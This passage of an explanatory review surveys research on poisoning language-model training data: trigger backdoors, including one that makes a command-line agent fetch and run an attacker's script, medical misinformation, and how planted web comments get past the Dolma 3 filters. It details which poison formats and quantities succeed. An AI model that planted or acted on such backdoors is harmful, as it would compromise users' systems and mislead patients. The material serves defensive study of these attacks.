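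A much smaller set worked when it targeted the behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues prepared 2,000 corrective examples in which the model answers a German question in English. By their description, the examples did not contain the trigger. The full set brought the attack success rate close to zero in Pythia. They had also fine-tuned a similar backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo, where about 100 of the examples brought the rate below 30%.

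So the defender did not need to know the trigger, but did need to know what the backdoor does. Someone who suspects a backdoor without knowing whether it produces German, gibberish or a dangerous command cannot write such examples. Training a model to answer German questions in English also makes it less useful to people who want German. Souly and colleagues meant the German replies to stand for harmful ones, and the approach is more practical against those because developers already train models to refuse harmful requests. They say they have not tested whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, likewise limits the result to simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours.

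### When 250 documents are not enough

Similar backdoors work in larger models. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models whose developers planted language-switching triggers in the training data. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and more than 98% of the time in those with 8 and 24 billion.

More complicated behaviour seems to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Their backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the web text from which a model first learns language. They then taught the models to follow instructions through clean post-training, which consisted of more than 140,000 curated examples, further training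 on preferred replies, and practice on command-line tasks that a program can check.

One trigger was an ordinary file path that contained the name of an AI company. The largest agent had 4 billion parameters, and 0.1% of its pretraining text was poisoned. After all three stages of post-training, it produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests with the trigger, and in 50.9% of single attempts on average. The 32-attempt figure had been 92.0% after the first stage, so the two later stages did not weaken the backdoor. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

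This is a better test of curated data than the German experiment because the clean examples taught good behaviour in general and contained neither the trigger nor a correction for it. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor would normally have data like this.

When Hu and colleagues used only 250 poisoned documents, however, none of their five models produced the command in testing. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, a 4-billion-parameter model produced it at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts. These were single runs. The documents were also shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much text. Some of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from document length rather than the difficulty of the behaviour.

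The attack's success rate depended heavily on the form of the poison. Sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the file path with the command gave a rate of 3.2%, while documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note describing a software change, gave the 92.7%. The prose documents also looked more natural, so a filter that searches for odd formatting would be more likely to miss them.

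The amount of clean data can matter too. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which models learn to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Adding clean examples to the 500 poisoned ones lowered the rate of German replies once training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. For 500 among 100,000, that means batches of fewer than about 200 examples.

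But clean data sometimes strengthened the backdoor. In training sets of the same size, the rate of German replies rose and then fell as the share of poisoned examples increased. Gemma-3-4b-it gave no German replies when trained only on 15,000 poisoned examples. A developer therefore cannot assume that adding more trusted text will weaken a backdoor.

Clean text dilutes general damage more reliably. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

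Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

The values of C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Halving the share of poison would halve the damage if a were 1 and cut it to a quarter if a were 2. Halder and colleagues prove that a is generally 2 if the training loss changes smoothly with ε around the best clean model. Their experiments gave values that were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful information. Because this damage depends on the share of poison, a developer can reduce it by adding clean text. The gibberish backdoor, by contrast, depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

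### False facts in medical text

A misinformation attack needs no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to answer an ordinary question falsely. *Layer of Truth* (2025) defines a model's belief as its preference between a true and a false completion of the same text. It proposes training on mixtures in which the false version makes up 0% to 100% of the examples. This setup suits a trusted set well, because the true version covers exactly the input the attacker targets.

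*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports how such a preference grows with repetition. Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 8% after training on one document for each of 40 false facts, 28% with 100 documents per fact and 32% with 500. The rate rose gradually and then largely levelled off, without a sharp threshold like the one between 100 and 250 gibberish documents.

In medicine, even a small change of this kind could hurt someone. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues trained a model on data that contained 0.001% medical misinformation, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

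Benchmarks can miss this kind of poison, much as clean accuracy misses a backdoor, because few of their questions concern the topics the attacker chose. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the primary sign that a medical model is safe and recommends tests with deliberate misinformation.

Choosing better sources would help somewhat. Alber and colleagues found that most of the medical terms in The Pile, a collection of training text, came from PubMed's articles and abstracts. A developer could keep these and drop medical pages from the open web. But that would also remove much of the advice written for patients, and edited journals contain errors too.

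Alber and colleagues instead screened the model's output by comparing its statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of fixed relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The graph is a trusted set in the sense that its relationships are true, and the model never trains on it. A defender can therefore use it without changing the model or knowing which documents were poisoned.

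The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful outputs, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The review reports that 81.3% of the flagged outputs were harmful (the precision), although the other two figures imply 80.3%. By either figure, about one in five flagged outputs was harmless.

Harmful statements are probably rarer in ordinary use than in a test, so more of the alarms would be false. Suppose a screen catches 92% of harmful statements and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of statements are harmful, about 84% of its alarms will be false. A knowledge graph also cannot confirm a true finding that is too new to be in it.

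A model retrained on truthful text may give the right answer again but still make bad decisions. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trains models on misinformation collected from Facebook and then on truthful text. It tests separately whether the model prefers the correct fact and whether it makes the right choice in a task that depends on that fact. A developer who ran only the first test could conclude too early that the model was repaired.

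### What text filters measure

Developers cannot compare an entire web scrape with a knowledge graph, so they mostly rely on filters that need little compute. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much planted text gets past such filters. The study used the filters for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, and considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites.

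Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues worked on downloaded copies, in which they replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of these. Each page then had to pass three filters:

1. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses, which 28.8% of the pages passed.
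2. A test for English, which 40.4% of the remaining pages passed.
3. A quality classifier, which 47.1% of the pages still left passed.

Filtering kept 5.5% of all the pages and 7.2% of those with their original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider this difference significant.

An attempt on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 across the three stages). Getting 250 documents through would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, of which about 6,400 would have comments. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so this route could affect more documents than taking over all of Wikipedia.

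The quality classifier is the filter that comes closest to using a trusted set. The developer chooses a reference collection, for instance encyclopedia articles or clear explanations, and trains a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. Pages that resemble the reference collection get high scores. The Dolma 3 classifier uses fastText, a simple method that averages one vector for each word or short phrase on the page:

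score = σ(w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n)

Here the v's are the vectors, w is a set of learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In a 500-word article about a medicine, changing "safe" to "unsafe" reverses the meaning but hardly changes the score, because only one word in 500 is different. Similarly, a 37-word comment makes up about 5% of a 750-word page, so the page's score depends mainly on what the site's owner wrote.

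Other methods have similar gaps:

| Method | What it measures | Does a well-written falsehood pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Length, symbols, repetition, blocked addresses | Yes, unless the site is blocked |
| Language test | Whether the text is in English | Yes |
| Removal of duplicates | Whether the same document appears elsewhere | Yes, if the attacker varies the wording |
| Quality classifier | Resemblance to a reference collection | Usually |
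| List of approved sources | Where the text appeared | Yes, if an approved source carries it |
| Curated post-training data | Whether replies show the wanted behaviour | Yes, unless reviewers check the facts |
| Knowledge graph | Agreement with stored relationships | Sometimes; the medical screen missed about 8% of harmful outputs |

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the false claims. Rewriting therefore helps against clumsily written poison but usually preserves false claims that are already well written.

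Developers also commonly sample favoured sources more often. If an encyclopedia makes up 1% of the text and the developer uses it three times, its share rises to about 2.9%. Its true statements then count for more against false ones elsewhere. This should do little against a backdoor from another source, since Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean text hardly mattered.

Heavier sampling can help an attacker who has poisoned the favoured source. If training goes through that source three times, 100 poisoned documents appear 300 times. This could matter because 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor and 250 were enough, although repeated copies may have less effect than new documents. Many developers now also give high-quality text more weight in a separate phase after pretraining, and Hu and colleagues note that the effect of this on poison is unknown.

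Evidence is mixed on how well curated post-training data can repair a model. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse, and then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. In the experiments with command-line agents, by contrast, larger models were more likely to show the backdoor after clean post-training.

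The results may differ because a general preference for a company is easy to shift with almost any further training, whereas the agents' backdoor depends on a trigger that the clean data never contained. The two studies also used different doses and measures. Neither tested a model close to the size of today's commercial ones, so it is unclear which result would hold for those.

### Learning which sources are reliable

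A developer might hope that a model learns to discount unreliable sources, rather than filtering them out. Training the model to predict the next word could reward this. Suppose documents with one mark usually agree with the rest of the data, and documents with another mark usually contradict it. A model that absorbs more from the first group will predict later documents better. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) investigated this in language models and in an experiment with handwritten digits, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They call the learning implicit because nobody trains the model to rate its sources.

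In the example, however, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the other training data. If most websites repeat the same mistake, a website that corrects it will look unreliable. An attacker could also publish accurate documents until the model gives the source more weight, and then add false ones.

A model can learn about sources only if it can tell them apart. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) makes this easier by putting the document's web address in front of its text, so that the model learns

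p(xₜ | address, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Near the end of pretraining, the method leaves out the addresses so that the model also works without them. The method made pretraining up to 33% faster. Adding a suitable address to a prompt improved results on some tasks and reduced harmful outputs.

The training loss still does not favour the truthful source. A model could accurately predict both a website that says antibiotics cure colds and one that says they don't. Someone must then choose the second site and put its address before the question. The method could make a list of trusted sources more useful, but the developer must still supply the list. The paper reports faster training, better task performance and fewer harmful outputs, but it did not study how the method interacts with post-training, and its results do not show that the method would stop a backdoor.

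A web address is also weak evidence of who wrote the text. A comment planted on a newspaper's website would carry the newspaper's address, and anyone who buys a lapsed domain can publish under its address. If the model has learned to rely on a site, an attacker who publishes there benefits from the site's reputation.

Using addresses can also make a model worse at handling short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested the approach on artificial texts generated by formal grammars, which let the researchers control each text's hidden properties. Models trained with metadata were worse than other models at inferring these properties from a short prompt, but about as good with a longer one. Many real questions are short and name no source, so a developer who relied on addresses to separate good sources from bad might have to add a trusted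 address to users' questions after training.
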